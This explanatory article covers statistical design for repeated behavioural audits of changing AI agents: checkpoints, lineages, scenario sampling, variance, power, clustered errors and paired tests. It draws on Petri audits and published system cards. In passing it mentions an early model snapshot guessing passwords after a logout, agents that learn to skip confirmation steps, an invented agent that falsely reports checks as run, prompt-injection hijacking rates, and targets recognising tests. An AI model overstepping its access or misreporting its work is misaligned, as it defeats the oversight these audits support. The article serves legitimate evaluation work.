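# Statistical design for repeated audits of changing AI agents: lineages, checkpoints, seeds and sample size

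## How a repeated audit of a changing agent works

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task over many steps, following instructions, calling tools and often keeping a memory from one task to the next. In a behavioural audit, a team puts the agent in a set of prepared situations, records what it does, and scores the records for worrying conduct, such as deceiving the user or exceeding its permissions. In a repeated audit, the team gives the agent the same test at several points in its history to learn whether the behaviour has changed and what changed it. Statisticians developed most of the methods for this long ago for trials in medicine, farming and schools. Agents have an advantage over patients and fields because a team can save a copy of an agent, return to it later, and rerun the agent's whole history from the same starting point.

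*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, describes an agent at any moment by four components: its model parameters (the weights, or numbers adjusted in training), its memory, its tools and skills, and its workflow, which for many agents is essentially a set of written instructions. Each component can change without the others. For example, taking notes changes only the agent's memory, and fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model, changes only its weights.

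One of the survey's examples is an agent that turns records of its successful tasks into reusable procedures. After a task, the agent has a record of its steps and receives feedback, such as the user accepting the result. It drafts candidate procedures from both, a selection rule picks one or none, and the agent stores any chosen procedure so that it is available from the start of the next task. Behaviour can get worse this way even if nobody inserts anything harmful. The selection rule keeps procedures that worked, and one that worked because it skipped a confirmation step may later be used in a task where the confirmation matters. Chen and colleagues present this only as a possible mechanism of drift, but they also cite experiments in which experience from harmless tasks made web-browsing and embodied agents less safe.

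An audit done before an agent stores its first procedure may no longer describe the agent after it has stored its tenth. The survey found little work that retests agents after they resume adapting.

A model changes during training, so developers face the same problem even without self-modification. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the safety and capability report published with the model in July, describes tests on several "snapshots" from the training process. For the most serious risks, Anthropic generally bases its final judgement on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Its alignment testing ran throughout post-training, the later stage that shapes a model into an assistant. Monitoring of internal use caught one early snapshot guessing passwords after an accidental logout. Figures in the card describe the final snapshot unless marked otherwise,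 so outside readers mostly see results from the end of the series. A second Anthropic model reviewed a near-final draft of the alignment section and flagged inconsistent references to snapshots. Such errors do real damage in a repeated audit, because a score is of little use to readers who can't tell which snapshot produced it.

### One audit, step by step

Much of this testing is now automated. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an automated behavioural audit covering thousands of simulated scenarios, which Anthropic calls its most comprehensive alignment test. The best-documented public tool of this kind is Petri, an open-source program that Anthropic released in October 2025 and has used in assessing every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that builds evaluation software.

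A Petri audit starts from a scenario written as a short passage of plain English. The running example in Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* describes a user who is unaware that they are near the start of a manic episode. It also specifies the behavior to test, which is whether the target (the agent being audited) will go along with irrational or destructive plans. The auditor, itself a language model, receives this passage. It then writes a system message for the target, declares any tools the scenario needs, and sends an opening message in which the user says they have been up for two days and want to empty their savings tonight and drive to Nevada. The target sees only what the auditor has set up.

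From there the two take turns. The target replies or calls a tool, and the auditor answers with another message or with a tool result it makes up, since no real code runs behind the tools. The default limit is 30 turns. The auditor can roll the conversation back to an earlier point and try something else, perhaps dropping the savings and asking for help with a spontaneous road trip. A rollback removes the abandoned branch from the target's history but not from the auditor's.

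When the conversation ends, the whole transcript goes to the judge, a third model, with the abandoned branches included. The judge scores it from 1 to 10 on each of a list of dimensions, 38 of them in the set that comes with Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, and writes justifications that cite particular messages. In the manic-episode example a typical result is a 6 for unprompted sycophancy, because the target helped with the logistics once the auditor had softened the request. A few dimensions rate the audit itself, such as whether the auditor set up a coherent scenario at all. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* recommends looking at these first, because a failed audit produces scores that have nothing to do with the target's behaviour. (A target that recognises the test is a separate trouble, which the more realistic scenarios of Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) reduced without removing.)

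The audit score is the average of all this over scenarios and repeats. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), the original technical report, warns that overall scores are rarely useful in absolute terms because they depend on how many of the scenarios invite the behaviour, though differences between models are generally informative. Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* gives similar advice and adds that the scoring rubric must stay the same, so a team that changes it must rerun every side of the comparison. A repeated audit consists entirely of comparisons, so the zero point of its scores can be arbitrary as long as it stays fixed.

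In the standard set-up of such a tool, the auditor invents the target's system message and tools. If the agent rewrites its own instructions, this discards what changed, so the team has to load the saved instructions, memory and tools along with the model. Petri allows a custom target with its own surrounding software, and Anthropic describes an add-on called Dish that can run tests with a model's real system prompt and surrounding software. Each attempt should also start from a fresh copy of the saved agent. Otherwise an agent with a memory carries notes from the first test into the second, and the audit itself changes the agent.

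### The layers of the data, and their names

Scores from a repeated audit are nested in levels. The top level is the intervention, the process whose effect the audit measures, such as fine-tuning, self-editing or accumulating memory. Papers use different names for the levels below it.

| Layer | Meaning | Also called |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arm | All the lineages under the same treatment, for instance with the intervention or without it | condition, group |
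| Lineage | One complete, independent repetition of the process from a common starting state, with all its checkpoints | trajectory, run |
| Checkpoint | A saved state of the agent (weights, instructions, memory and tools) that a team can audit again later | snapshot |
| Scenario | A test situation for the agent | seed, seed instruction |
| Episode | One attempt by the agent at one scenario, from first message to last | trajectory, sample |

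Scenarios are crossed with checkpoints and lineages, because the same hundred scenarios can appear at every checkpoint of every lineage. Each episode belongs to exactly one scenario at one checkpoint, and each checkpoint belongs to exactly one lineage.

Two words in the right-hand column are ambiguous. "Trajectory" can mean one conversation, as it does in Anthropic's notes on Petri 2.0, or the agent's whole course through training or self-modification. "We sampled 500 trajectories" could therefore mean 500 conversations with one saved agent or 500 repetitions of the entire process. "Seed" in Petri means the written scenario, and Meridian Labs uses "seed", "seed instruction" and "scenario" interchangeably. Elsewhere in machine learning, a seed is the number that starts a random-number generator. Below, "random seed" means that number, "scenario" means the test situation, and "trajectory" does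 not appear. Petri's documentation also uses "checkpoint" for a point in a conversation that the auditor can return to, and "epochs" for repeats of a scenario, whereas in training an epoch is one pass through the data.

A large count in a low layer gives little information about a higher one. In the 2025 pilot, Anthropic ran 111 scenarios with five auditor models, producing 555 transcripts for each target. Five judges scored every transcript, which gave 2,775 scores per target, all from the same 111 scenarios. The Opus 5 card reports a more extreme example, a test of how often planted instructions could hijack the model while it operated a computer. Anthropic made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios. With extended thinking and the extra safeguards both off, 11 of the 2,800 attempts (0.39%) succeeded, all in the same scenario. The test therefore provides only 14 observations of how the success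 of such attacks varies across situations, and 13 of them are zero. Similarly, a thousand episodes from one lineage provide only one observation at the lineage level.

### An invented audit

This example and its numbers are invented. A company has an office agent that rewrites its own instructions after each batch of work, and it does this ten times. The audit team saves a checkpoint before the first rewrite and another after each rewrite, for a total of eleven. At every checkpoint, the team runs the same 100 scenarios five times each, which makes 500 episodes per checkpoint and 5,500 per lineage.

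The unwanted behaviour is telling the user that a check has been run when it hasn't. The judge records 1 for an episode if the agent does this and 0 otherwise. (Teams can also convert a graded scale to a yes-or-no record. For its whistleblowing rates, Anthropic counted only transcripts that scored 9 or 10.) The behaviour occurs in 20% of episodes at the start, and the team wants to detect a rise to 25%.

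How hard that is depends on the scatter, which on the 0 to 1 scale has these sizes:

- The variance between scenarios is 0.06. Its square root is about 0.24, so the scenarios' own rates typically lie some 24 points from the average: many almost never bring out the behaviour, and a few do so more often than not.
- The variance between episodes of one scenario is 0.10. Added to the 0.06 it gives 0.16, which is what a yes-or-no record with a 20% rate must have (0.2 × 0.8).
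- Independent repetitions of the ten rewrites end in different places. At the last checkpoint the lineages' true rates have a standard deviation of 4 points.

If the process raised the average rate to 25%, about two lineages in three would finish between 21% and 29%, and an occasional one would finish no worse than it began.

### Standard error, confidence interval, significance and power

The standard error of an estimate is the standard deviation it would have if the team repeated the whole measurement many times. If each repetition at the first checkpoint of the invented audit draws 100 new scenarios of the same kind and runs each five times, the variance of the average is 0.06/100 + 0.10/500 = 0.0008. The standard error is the square root of this, 0.028, or 2.8 points. It depends on what the team chooses to repeat, and is smaller if each repetition reruns the same scenarios and larger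 if it restarts the agent's history.

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the estimate to 1.96 above it, which here is 14.5% to 25.5%. In the long run, 95% of intervals built this way contain the true value.

To test for a change, the team divides the estimated change by its standard error and reports a change if the result is above 1.96 or below −1.96. The significance level is the probability of reporting a change when nothing has changed, and with a cut-off of 1.96 it is 5%. Some differences are too small to need a formal test. When Anthropic switched on the extra safeguards in the hijacking test described above, the success rate rose from 0.39% to 0.43%. The difference is one more success in 2,800 attempts, and Anthropic treats it as noise.

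Power is the probability that the test detects a real change of a stated size. The usual target is 80%. The minimum detectable change is the smallest true change that a design detects with 80% power at the 5% level, and it equals 2.8 times the standard error of the change. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, the test's cut-off in standard errors, and 0.84, because 80% of a normal distribution lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. To detect a change of 5 points, the team therefore needs a standard error of no more than about 1.8 points.

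A careless version of the invented audit misses that by a wide margin. If the team drew a new set of 100 scenarios for the last checkpoint, the standard error of the difference between first and last would be 2.8 × √2, or 4 points, even with the variances unchanged and the differences between lineages left out. The power to detect a 5-point rise would be about 24%. Three times in four the team would find nothing significant, and it would be quite wrong to conclude that the agent hadn't changed. (Two figures turn up twice here by accident. 2.8 is both the standard error of one checkpoint in points and the multiplier for power, and 4 points is both the standard error of this difference and the spread between lineages.)

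### Three questions that need different designs

Suppose the invented agent scores 20% at the first checkpoint and 26% at the last. People will ask at least three different questions about this 6-point increase, often in the same words.

Someone deciding whether to keep the latest version of an agent or go back to an older one needs to know whether one particular checkpoint is worse than another. Both checkpoints are fixed, so one lineage is enough, and running more scenarios and episodes will keep making the comparison more precise. Comparisons between released models are mostly of this kind. For example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model's election-integrity results were slightly below those of Opus 5 but within the margin of error.

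A company about to apply the same process to a thousand customers' agents needs to know instead whether the process *tends* to make agents worse. The agents it cares about don't exist yet. A single bad lineage proves that the process can end badly, and for a severe enough behaviour that may be all the company needs to know. But it doesn't show how the process turns out on average, and auditing the same lineage more thoroughly doesn't help, because each lineage counts as only one observation for this question. The team has to run the process several times from the same starting state and let each run develop independently.

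Even a rise in every lineage doesn't prove that the rewriting caused it. Over the same weeks, the provider may have updated the judge model, the agent's other tools may have changed, or the batches of work may have filled its memory with material that would have shifted its behaviour under any instructions. To separate the effect of rewriting from these other causes, the team needs control lineages that go through the same batches, waiting time and audits, but with the self-editing removed or replaced by a neutral change, such as a rewording that keeps the meaning. The team then estimates the effect by subtracting the change in the control lineages from the change in the lineages that rewrote their instructions. If the controls also went from 20% to 26%, the rewriting probably didn't cause the rise.

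## Why the same checkpoint scores differently each time

Repeated audits of one saved agent rarely give the same score, even with the same scenarios, auditor and judge. This variation is called noise, and a real change in behaviour has to be distinguished from it. Much of the noise comes from the agent's model, which picks each token (a word or piece of a word) by a weighted random draw. A setting called temperature controls how often the draw departs from the most likely token. Tools also time out and search results change, and in a conversational audit the auditor and the judge make random draws too.

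### Ten runs of the same agent

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured this noise for coding agents on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark has 500 issues from open-source software projects, and automated tests check whether the agent's fix works. The study covered all twelve combinations of three models, two scaffolds (the software that feeds a model its context and carries out its tool calls) and two temperatures. Each configuration had ten runs, where a run is one pass through the 500 tasks and its score is the percentage solved. This gave 60,000 episodes in total.

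The best and worst of a configuration's ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviations ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. One of the models, DeepSWE-preview, averaged 31.4% in the simpler scaffold, but a team that ran it once could have reported anything from 28.8% to 32.4%. Most papers run an agent only once per task, so a published gain of 2 or 3 points may be due to chance alone.

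Scores can vary even at temperature 0, which should in theory remove the randomness by making the model always pick the likeliest token. At that setting, Qwen3-32B scored anywhere from 19.8% to 25.2% in the scaffold R2E-Gym. Computers round when they add, so the result depends slightly on the order of the additions, which varies with the hardware and with how a server groups incoming requests. When two tokens are almost tied, a rounding difference can change which one the model picks. In four of the six comparisons, the standard deviation was larger at temperature 0 than at the recommended setting, but a standard deviation from ten runs is uncertain by about a quarter, so the increases could be chance.

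Episodes of the same task diverge early. For DeepSWE-preview in the simpler scaffold, the median position of the first differing token was 5 at temperature 1 and 56 at temperature 0. The split usually came within the first 1% of the record. One pair of episodes at temperature 0 shows how a trivial difference can grow into a different result. In both, Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens about a change to the web framework Django. In one episode, the agent then searched a single file, inserted its code in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it searched the whole directory, read more of the code and succeeded. However, an early split doesn't prove that the outcome was settled early, since two wordings of the same plan also count as a split.

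### Variation between scenarios and between episodes

DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Given five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time, so it had mixed results on about 37% of tasks and the same result on all five attempts for the rest. A score therefore varies both because tasks have different success rates and because the same task can turn out differently on each attempt.

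Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the two in a form that suits an audit. Take S scenarios, drawn at random from a wider set, with R episodes each. Then

variance of the audit score = (between-scenario variance)/S + (episode variance)/(S × R)

and the standard error is the square root. Every extra episode shrinks the episode term, but only extra scenarios shrink the between-scenario term.

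In the invented audit the two terms are 0.0006 and 0.0002. If the team cares about these 100 scenarios and no others, luck in choosing scenarios plays no part. Only the 0.0002 remains, and the standard error is 1.4 points. If the 100 scenarios stand for a wider set, both terms count and the standard error is the 2.8 points worked out earlier. More repeats help much less in that case:

| Episodes per scenario | Standard error, the 100 scenarios are the whole target | Standard error, they are a sample |
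| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.2 points | 4.0 points |
| 2 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| 50 | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| no limit | 0 | 2.4 |

The 2.4 is the square root of 0.0006, and no number of repeat episodes brings the standard error below it. Running 500 different scenarios once each, for the same total of 500 episodes, would give 1.8 points. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) give the general rule in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*. With a fixed number of episodes the episode term is constant, so a team should use as many scenarios as it has before it repeats any. In their example, which has 400 episodes and a between-scenario variance five times the episode variance, 100 scenarios with four episodes each give a standard error 68% lower than ten scenarios with forty. In practice, though, good scenarios take work to write, whereas repeats need only computing. A team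 also needs to run some scenarios at least twice, because it can't estimate the two variances separately if it runs each scenario only once.

#### Estimating the two variances

A team that only needs the standard error for sampled scenarios can skip the decomposition. It can average the five episodes of each scenario, divide the variance of the 100 averages by 100, and take the square root. In the invented audit, the averages have a variance of 0.08, so the standard error is the square root of 0.0008, or 2.8 points, as before.

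That 0.08 is larger than the between-scenario variance of 0.06 because the variance of each five-episode average still includes a fifth of the episode variance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) shows that subtracting this share matters a lot when repeats are few, and that adding more questions doesn't remove the error. The formula that Mustahsan and colleagues print omits the subtraction. This probably explains why, oddly, the between-question share of variance in their results falls as they add trials, for example from 0.648 with two trials to 0.561 with 64. They attribute the fall to regression to the mean. But applying the formula without the subtraction to their 64-trial figures is enough to reproduce their two-trial figures to within 0.01 in five of six series.

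Another common shortcut is to run the whole test a few times and take the standard deviation of the totals. Wang simulated 100 coin-toss questions with five answers each. The variance computed from the five totals had a typical error of about 70%, compared with about 3% when the variance was computed question by question and then averaged. The question-by-question method assumes that randomness affects each question independently. Server faults that spoil a whole run and differences between lineages both break this assumption.

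#### What the intraclass correlation adds

Mustahsan and colleagues ran agents 64 times on each question of the GAIA benchmark, which tests reasoning and tool use, and on each of 50 questions sampled from the FRAMES benchmark, which require facts from several documents. They recommend reporting the intraclass correlation alongside accuracy. Here, it is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between questions. It ranged from 0.304 to 0.774 on GAIA and from 0.496 to 0.735 on FRAMES. In the invented audit, the between-question variance is 0.06 and the total variance is 0.16, so the intraclass correlation is 0.375.

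They go too far in interpreting a low correlation as a sign of an inconsistent agent or of questions too alike in difficulty, and in saying that an accuracy gain is trustworthy only if the correlation rises too. Their lowest correlation is for GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, where it got 6.6% right. Its episode variance there works out at about 0.04, less than half of GPT-5's 0.09 on the same questions, although GPT-5 had the much higher correlation of 0.629. GPT-4o failed at nearly everything, so its results differed little between questions. An audit of a rare behaviour will show much the same pattern, so a team should plan from the two variances and not from their ratio.

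The same paper also gives a standard-error formula that treats all episodes as independent. For the invented audit it yields √(0.16/500), or 1.8 points, which is too large if the 100 scenarios are the whole target and too small if they are a sample. (The intervals in the paper's own results are far wider than this formula would make them.)

Lowering the temperature doesn't solve this problem. A yes-or-no record with rate p has a total variance of p(1 − p), so if the rate stays the same, any variance removed between episodes reappears between scenarios, where repeats can't average it away. Miller gives the example of a true-or-false test whose questions have success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1. At temperature 0, the variance between episodes vanishes and the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The rate often changes too. DeepSWE-preview's average, for example, fell from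 31.4% to 20.4% at temperature 0. Results from an audit at an unusual temperature may therefore not apply to the agent people use.

### When the scenarios are the target and when they are a sample

The smaller standard error is right when the conclusion concerns only the listed scenarios. Wang gives the example of a driving theory test with public questions, where the aim is to know those questions. The same would apply to an office agent that carries out exactly 100 kinds of check, with one scenario for each, or to a narrow technical question, such as whether rerunning last month's test today would give the same score.

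Most audits support broader claims than that. A company that says its agent misreports checks in 20% of situations like these is making a claim about situations it didn't test, so it needs the larger figure. Wang criticises Terminal-Bench, a set of fewer than 100 command-line tasks for agents, for confidence intervals that reflect only the variation between runs. A chart of one agent's scores at successive checkpoints has the same weakness if every point uses the same scenarios. The fluctuations in the line come from episode noise, and a smooth line is no evidence that other scenarios would have given similar results.

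A score's standard error depends on whether the score is meant to describe the tasks tested or tasks of that kind in general. Ten runs of the coding agent DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, all on the same 500 tasks, had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If each run had used 500 fresh tasks of the same kind, the standard deviation would have been √(0.344 × 0.656/500), or 2.1 points. Averaging the ten runs cuts the standard error to about 0.5 points for these 500 tasks, but only to about 1.6 points for tasks of this kind in general, because all ten runs share one set of tasks.

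Auditors don't draw scenarios at random. They write the situations they expect to be revealing, or have a model write them, and Miller calls the wider population of questions hypothetical and unseen. Even the larger standard error covers only chance variation in which scenarios were drawn, and any bias in how the team chose them adds error beyond that. The lack of random sampling is therefore no reason to prefer the smaller standard error.

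Some tests fall in between, because their scenarios come from a finite list. For these tests, survey statisticians multiply the between-scenario term by 1 − S/N, where N is the length of the list. If the 100 scenarios in the invented example were a random half of a list of 200, the variance would be 0.0003 + 0.0002 and the standard error 2.2 points. The standard error would be 1.4 points with a list of exactly 100, because the factor would be zero, and would approach 2.8 points with a very long list. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tried to predict the precision of two benchmarks from earlier data and found that omitting such factors produced errors of 13% to 35%.

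### How many runs it takes to detect a difference

Bjarnason and colleagues turn their measurements into a planning table for comparing two agents. Suppose each agent gets n runs and single runs have a standard deviation of σ. The average of n runs has a standard error of σ/√n, and the difference between two such averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For 80% power at the 5% level, the true difference Δ must be at least 2.8 of these standard errors. Solving for n gives

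n ≥ 2 × (2.8 × σ/Δ)²

With σ at 1.5 points, the median in their data, and Δ at 2 points, this is 2 × 2.1² = 8.8, so nine runs per agent. Halving the difference to 1 point quadruples the result to 35.3, so 36 runs. The other entries follow in the same way:

| Difference to detect | σ = 0.7 points | σ = 1.5 points | σ = 1.8 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 point | 8 runs | 36 runs | 51 runs |
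| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nine runs for each of two agents take 9,000 episodes, and 36 runs each take 36,000. A team without earlier data needs more runs than the smallest entries, because the multiplier 2.8 assumes that σ is already known, and two or three runs are far too few to estimate it. The calculation also assumes that run scores are normally distributed. Eleven of the twelve configurations passed a normality test, but with ten runs the test could detect only large departures from normality.

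In the invented audit, each run puts each of the 100 scenarios to the agent once, so σ is √(0.10/100), or 3.2 percentage points. Detecting a rise of 5 points would take seven runs per checkpoint. With the team's five runs, the minimum detectable change is 5.6 points.

All of this holds for one fixed set of tasks. The formula leaves out variation from new scenarios, because every run in the data used the same 500 tasks. If the invented team drew 100 new scenarios for the last checkpoint, variation between scenarios alone would put the minimum detectable change at 2.8 × √2 × 2.4, or about 9.7 points, however many runs it made. Much of that variation cancels when both checkpoints face the same scenarios. The formula also leaves out variation from new lineages, because all the runs at a given setting used the same trained model.

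### Scenarios that come in families

The variance formula treats each scenario as an independent draw, but real scenarios often come in groups, such as ten versions of one template with different names and sums of money, or several situations in the same simulated office. If the agent misbehaves in one scenario, it will probably misbehave in others from the same group, so the test has fewer independent scenarios than it appears to have.

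Miller uses the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences. Write s for a scenario's score and m for the average over all n scenarios. For every pair of scenarios in the same family, the analyst multiplies their deviations from the average, (s₁ − m) × (s₂ − m). The analyst then sums these products, counting each pair in both orders, divides by n², and adds the result to the ordinary variance of m. When scenarios in a family deviate in the same direction, their products are positive and the standard error grows. If their scores are unrelated, the products cancel and the standard error stays the same. If their scores are always identical, each family counts as a single observation. For Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, three times the ordinary 0.44. It was nearly double the ordinary error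 on a mathematics test with the same questions in several languages, but only a tenth larger on another reading test.

Suppose the invented audit's 100 scenarios were ten variants of each of ten templates, and half of the between-scenario variance was between templates. The variance of the audit's score would then be 0.03/10 + 0.03/100 + 0.10/500 = 0.0035, and the standard error would be 5.9 points instead of 2.8.

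Qiu measured an even stronger effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems generated from templates. The standard deviation of scores on 100 problems was 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. Ordinary 95% intervals barely changed in width, and with ten templates they contained the true score only 51% of the time. The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, because tasks from the same software project have little in common beyond their difficulty.

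Clustered methods need a reasonable number of families, though. With ten templates, 95% intervals from a resampling version of the clustered standard error contained the true score 85% of the time. Coverage was 53% with 40 SWE-bench tasks from two projects, and zero with one project, because a single family contains no information on how families differ. Qiu instead estimates the correlation ρ between siblings from earlier results and multiplies the ordinary standard error by √(1 + (V − 1)ρ), with V scenarios per family. For ten variants per template and a ρ of 0.74, the multiplier is 2.8. This correction raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. A team that audits a series of checkpoints already has earlier results to use, but it should recompute ρ as the agent changes, since ρ differed considerably between agents on SWE-bench. The correction worked badly for scores of the form "at least one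 success in 16 attempts", where coverage with ten templates was only 76%. Audit scores that record whether an agent *ever* did something have this form.

### Intervals for small tests and rare behaviour

The 1.96 standard errors used for a 95% interval come from the central limit theorem, by which averages of many independent observations follow a normal distribution. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that specialised tests often have too few questions for this to apply. They simulated 80,000 results from small tests with known true rates and checked how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 independent questions, the normal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, were no better.

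The normal interval is least reliable near 0% and 100%, where the rates measured in audits of serious misconduct tend to fall. If an agent misbehaves in none of 20 independent episodes, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 0% to 0%, wrongly implying that the behaviour is impossible. Bowyer and colleagues recommend two replacements for yes-or-no records. The Wilson interval contains every true rate at which the observed count would be unsurprising, with the standard error calculated from each candidate rate. For 0 out of 20 it runs from 0% to 16%. The Bayesian interval starts with all rates equally likely and updates on the data, so k cases in N episodes give a beta distribution with parameters 1 + k and 1 + N − k. For 0 out of 20 its upper limit is also 16%. The older Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities and gives an upper limit of 17%; it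 is safe but usually wider than necessary.

None of these fits five episodes of each scenario, because repeats of one scenario aren't independent. For grouped data, Bowyer and colleagues propose a Bayesian model in which every group has its own rate, drawn from a beta distribution around the overall rate θ. A parameter d controls how tightly the group rates cluster around θ. The intraclass correlation equals 1/(d + 1), so the invented audit's 0.375 corresponds to a d of about 1.7. In their simulations of grouped questions, no other method they tried, including clustered standard errors, had the right coverage at every sample size. Bayesian intervals are usually criticized for depending on the analyst's starting assumptions. Bowyer and colleagues respond by assuming as little as possible, and when they deliberately mismatched the assumptions, coverage was generally no worse than that of the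 normal interval.

Miller recommends the normal approximation with large numbers of questions in mind, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works with thousands, so they disagree less than the title suggests. The approximation is accurate enough for the invented audit's overall score of 20% over 100 scenarios, but it is less reliable for parts of the audit. For example, a scenario with no misbehaviour in its five episodes has a Wilson interval from 0% to 43%, so it would be premature to call it safe.

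Even with a better interval, the team also has to decide what to count. In the hijacking test of Claude Opus 5, treating all 2,800 attempts as independent gives a Wilson interval of 0.2% to 0.7% for the success rate. But the successes all came from one of the 14 scenarios, and the interval for the share of such scenarios in which an attack can succeed at all is 1% to 31%.

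## Reusing scenarios and random seeds across checkpoints

An audit score depends heavily on which scenarios the team wrote. The team can make the change in score between two checkpoints depend less on that choice by running the same scenarios on both, which statisticians call pairing. A scenario that strongly invites the unwanted behaviour then raises both scores, and most of its effect disappears when the team subtracts one from the other.

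### Paired differences

For scores A and B from two checkpoints,

variance of (B − A) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance measures how much the two scores rise and fall together as the choice of scenarios varies. It is zero when the team draws fresh scenarios at each checkpoint, and the difference in the invented audit then has a variance of 0.0016, from the standard error of 4.0 points worked out earlier. If the team instead uses the same 100 scenarios at both checkpoints, and every scenario's true rate changes by the same amount, the covariance equals the whole between-scenario term, 0.06/100 = 0.0006. The variance of the difference falls to 0.0016 − 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0004, and the standard error to 2.0 points. The team would need 400 fresh scenarios at each checkpoint to get the same standard error.

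Real changes rarely affect every scenario equally. A rewritten instruction might make the office agent skip checks on invoices without changing how it handles calendars. If the true change varies across scenarios with a variance of 0.01 (a standard deviation of 10 points around the average change), this adds 0.01/100 to the variance of the estimated average change, and the standard error becomes 2.2 points. The power to detect a 5-point rise is about 61%, compared with 24% for fresh scenarios.

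With real data, the team subtracts each scenario's average at the first checkpoint from its average at the last, then calculates the standard error of these 100 differences as it would for the 100 averages of a single checkpoint. A common mistake is to combine the two checkpoints' separate standard errors as if they were independent, which gives 4.0 points again and loses the benefit of pairing. Readers make the same mistake when they compare two checkpoints by checking whether their error bars overlap.

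Miller recommends paired differences whenever two models answer the same questions, since even unrelated models tend to do badly on the same questions, but he understates the gain in his worked example. For two sets of scores with a variance of 1/12 each, no episode noise and a correlation of 0.5, he says the variance of the difference falls by a third, from 1/6 to 1/9. His formula gives 1/12, which is a fall of one half. In general, if both scores have the same variance, pairing multiplies the variance of the difference by one minus their correlation.

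Leaderboard data fit this rule well. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models on a public leaderboard and found that an unpaired design needs a median of 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one, with a range of 1.33 to 5.39. The paper attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's planning formula is paired. In the invented audit the ratio is 0.0016/0.0005, or 3.2, which is plausible for two versions of one agent.

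When scenarios come in families, the team still needs the clustered standard error, calculated from the differences in scores rather than the scores themselves. Kotawala compared adjacent models in the top ten on the benchmark MMLU-Pro and judged four of the nine gaps too small for the test to detect at 80% power, or six after allowing for clustering by subject.

### Episodes that switch

For yes-or-no records there is a simpler way to see where the information comes from. Suppose the invented team runs each scenario once at the first checkpoint and once at the last, with these results:

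| | Misbehaves at the last checkpoint | Behaves at the last checkpoint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misbehaves at the first checkpoint | 12 | 8 |
| Behaves at the first checkpoint | 13 | 67 |

The misbehaviour rate has risen from 20% to 25%. The 12 scenarios with misbehaviour both times and the 67 with none don't affect this difference. It comes from the 21 that switched, 13 to misbehaviour and 8 away from it, which gives (13 − 8)/100. If the agent hadn't changed, each switch would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven would happen 38% of the time, so the rise isn't surprising.

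This is McNemar's test. The exact version uses the coin-toss probabilities directly. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* illustrates it with 20 problems, of which a new method fixes eight and breaks one. The 11 problems on which the methods agree drop out, and the probability of a split of eight to one or worse is 20/512, or 3.9%. So *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) has a significant result in its example from only nine informative cases. For larger counts, there is an approximation, which *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) states in this form, with b and c as the numbers of switches in each direction:

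χ² = (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c)

A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, so the invented table's value of 16/21, or 0.76, is not significant. The exact and approximate versions of the test can disagree near the threshold. Kotawala found a gap of 0.46 points between two models on 10,042 questions, with a p-value of 0.049 by an approximate test and 0.054 by the exact one. A team should therefore choose its version before it sees the data.

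The formula also shows why the net change isn't enough to plan a test. A rise of 5 points could come from 13 switches one way and 8 the other, or from 5 switches that all go the same way. In the second case, the exact p-value is 0.06. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020), a study of underpowered language experiments, points out that the power of McNemar's test depends on the size of the test set, the true difference and how often the two systems agree.

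With five episodes per scenario, averaging within each scenario before comparing checkpoints accounts for the dependence between repeats. Pairing the episodes in order and running McNemar's test on 500 pairs treats repeats of one scenario as independent. In the invented audit, this makes the implied standard error slightly too small, at 2.0 points instead of 2.2. With 50 repeats per scenario, it would be 0.6 points instead of 1.2.

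### Which random seeds to share

The team can also reuse the test's random seeds across checkpoints, as it does scenarios. The process that changes the agent must use different seeds in each lineage.

| Random seed | What it controls | Across checkpoints | Across lineages |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training or self-editing | Order of the training data or batches of work; the draws behind each rewrite | One process runs through them all | Different |
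| Environment | Names, files, prices and tool faults in the simulated office | Same | Same |
| Agent sampling | The agent's choice of tokens during the test | Same if convenient | Same or different |
| Auditor | The auditor's messages and the tool results it makes up | Same if convenient | Same or different |
| Judge | The judge's draws when it scores a transcript | Different | Different |

Lineages that share a process seed could turn out nearly identical, which would hide how much the process varies. However, a lineage that rewrites its instructions can share a seed with its control, so that both receive the same batches in the same order.

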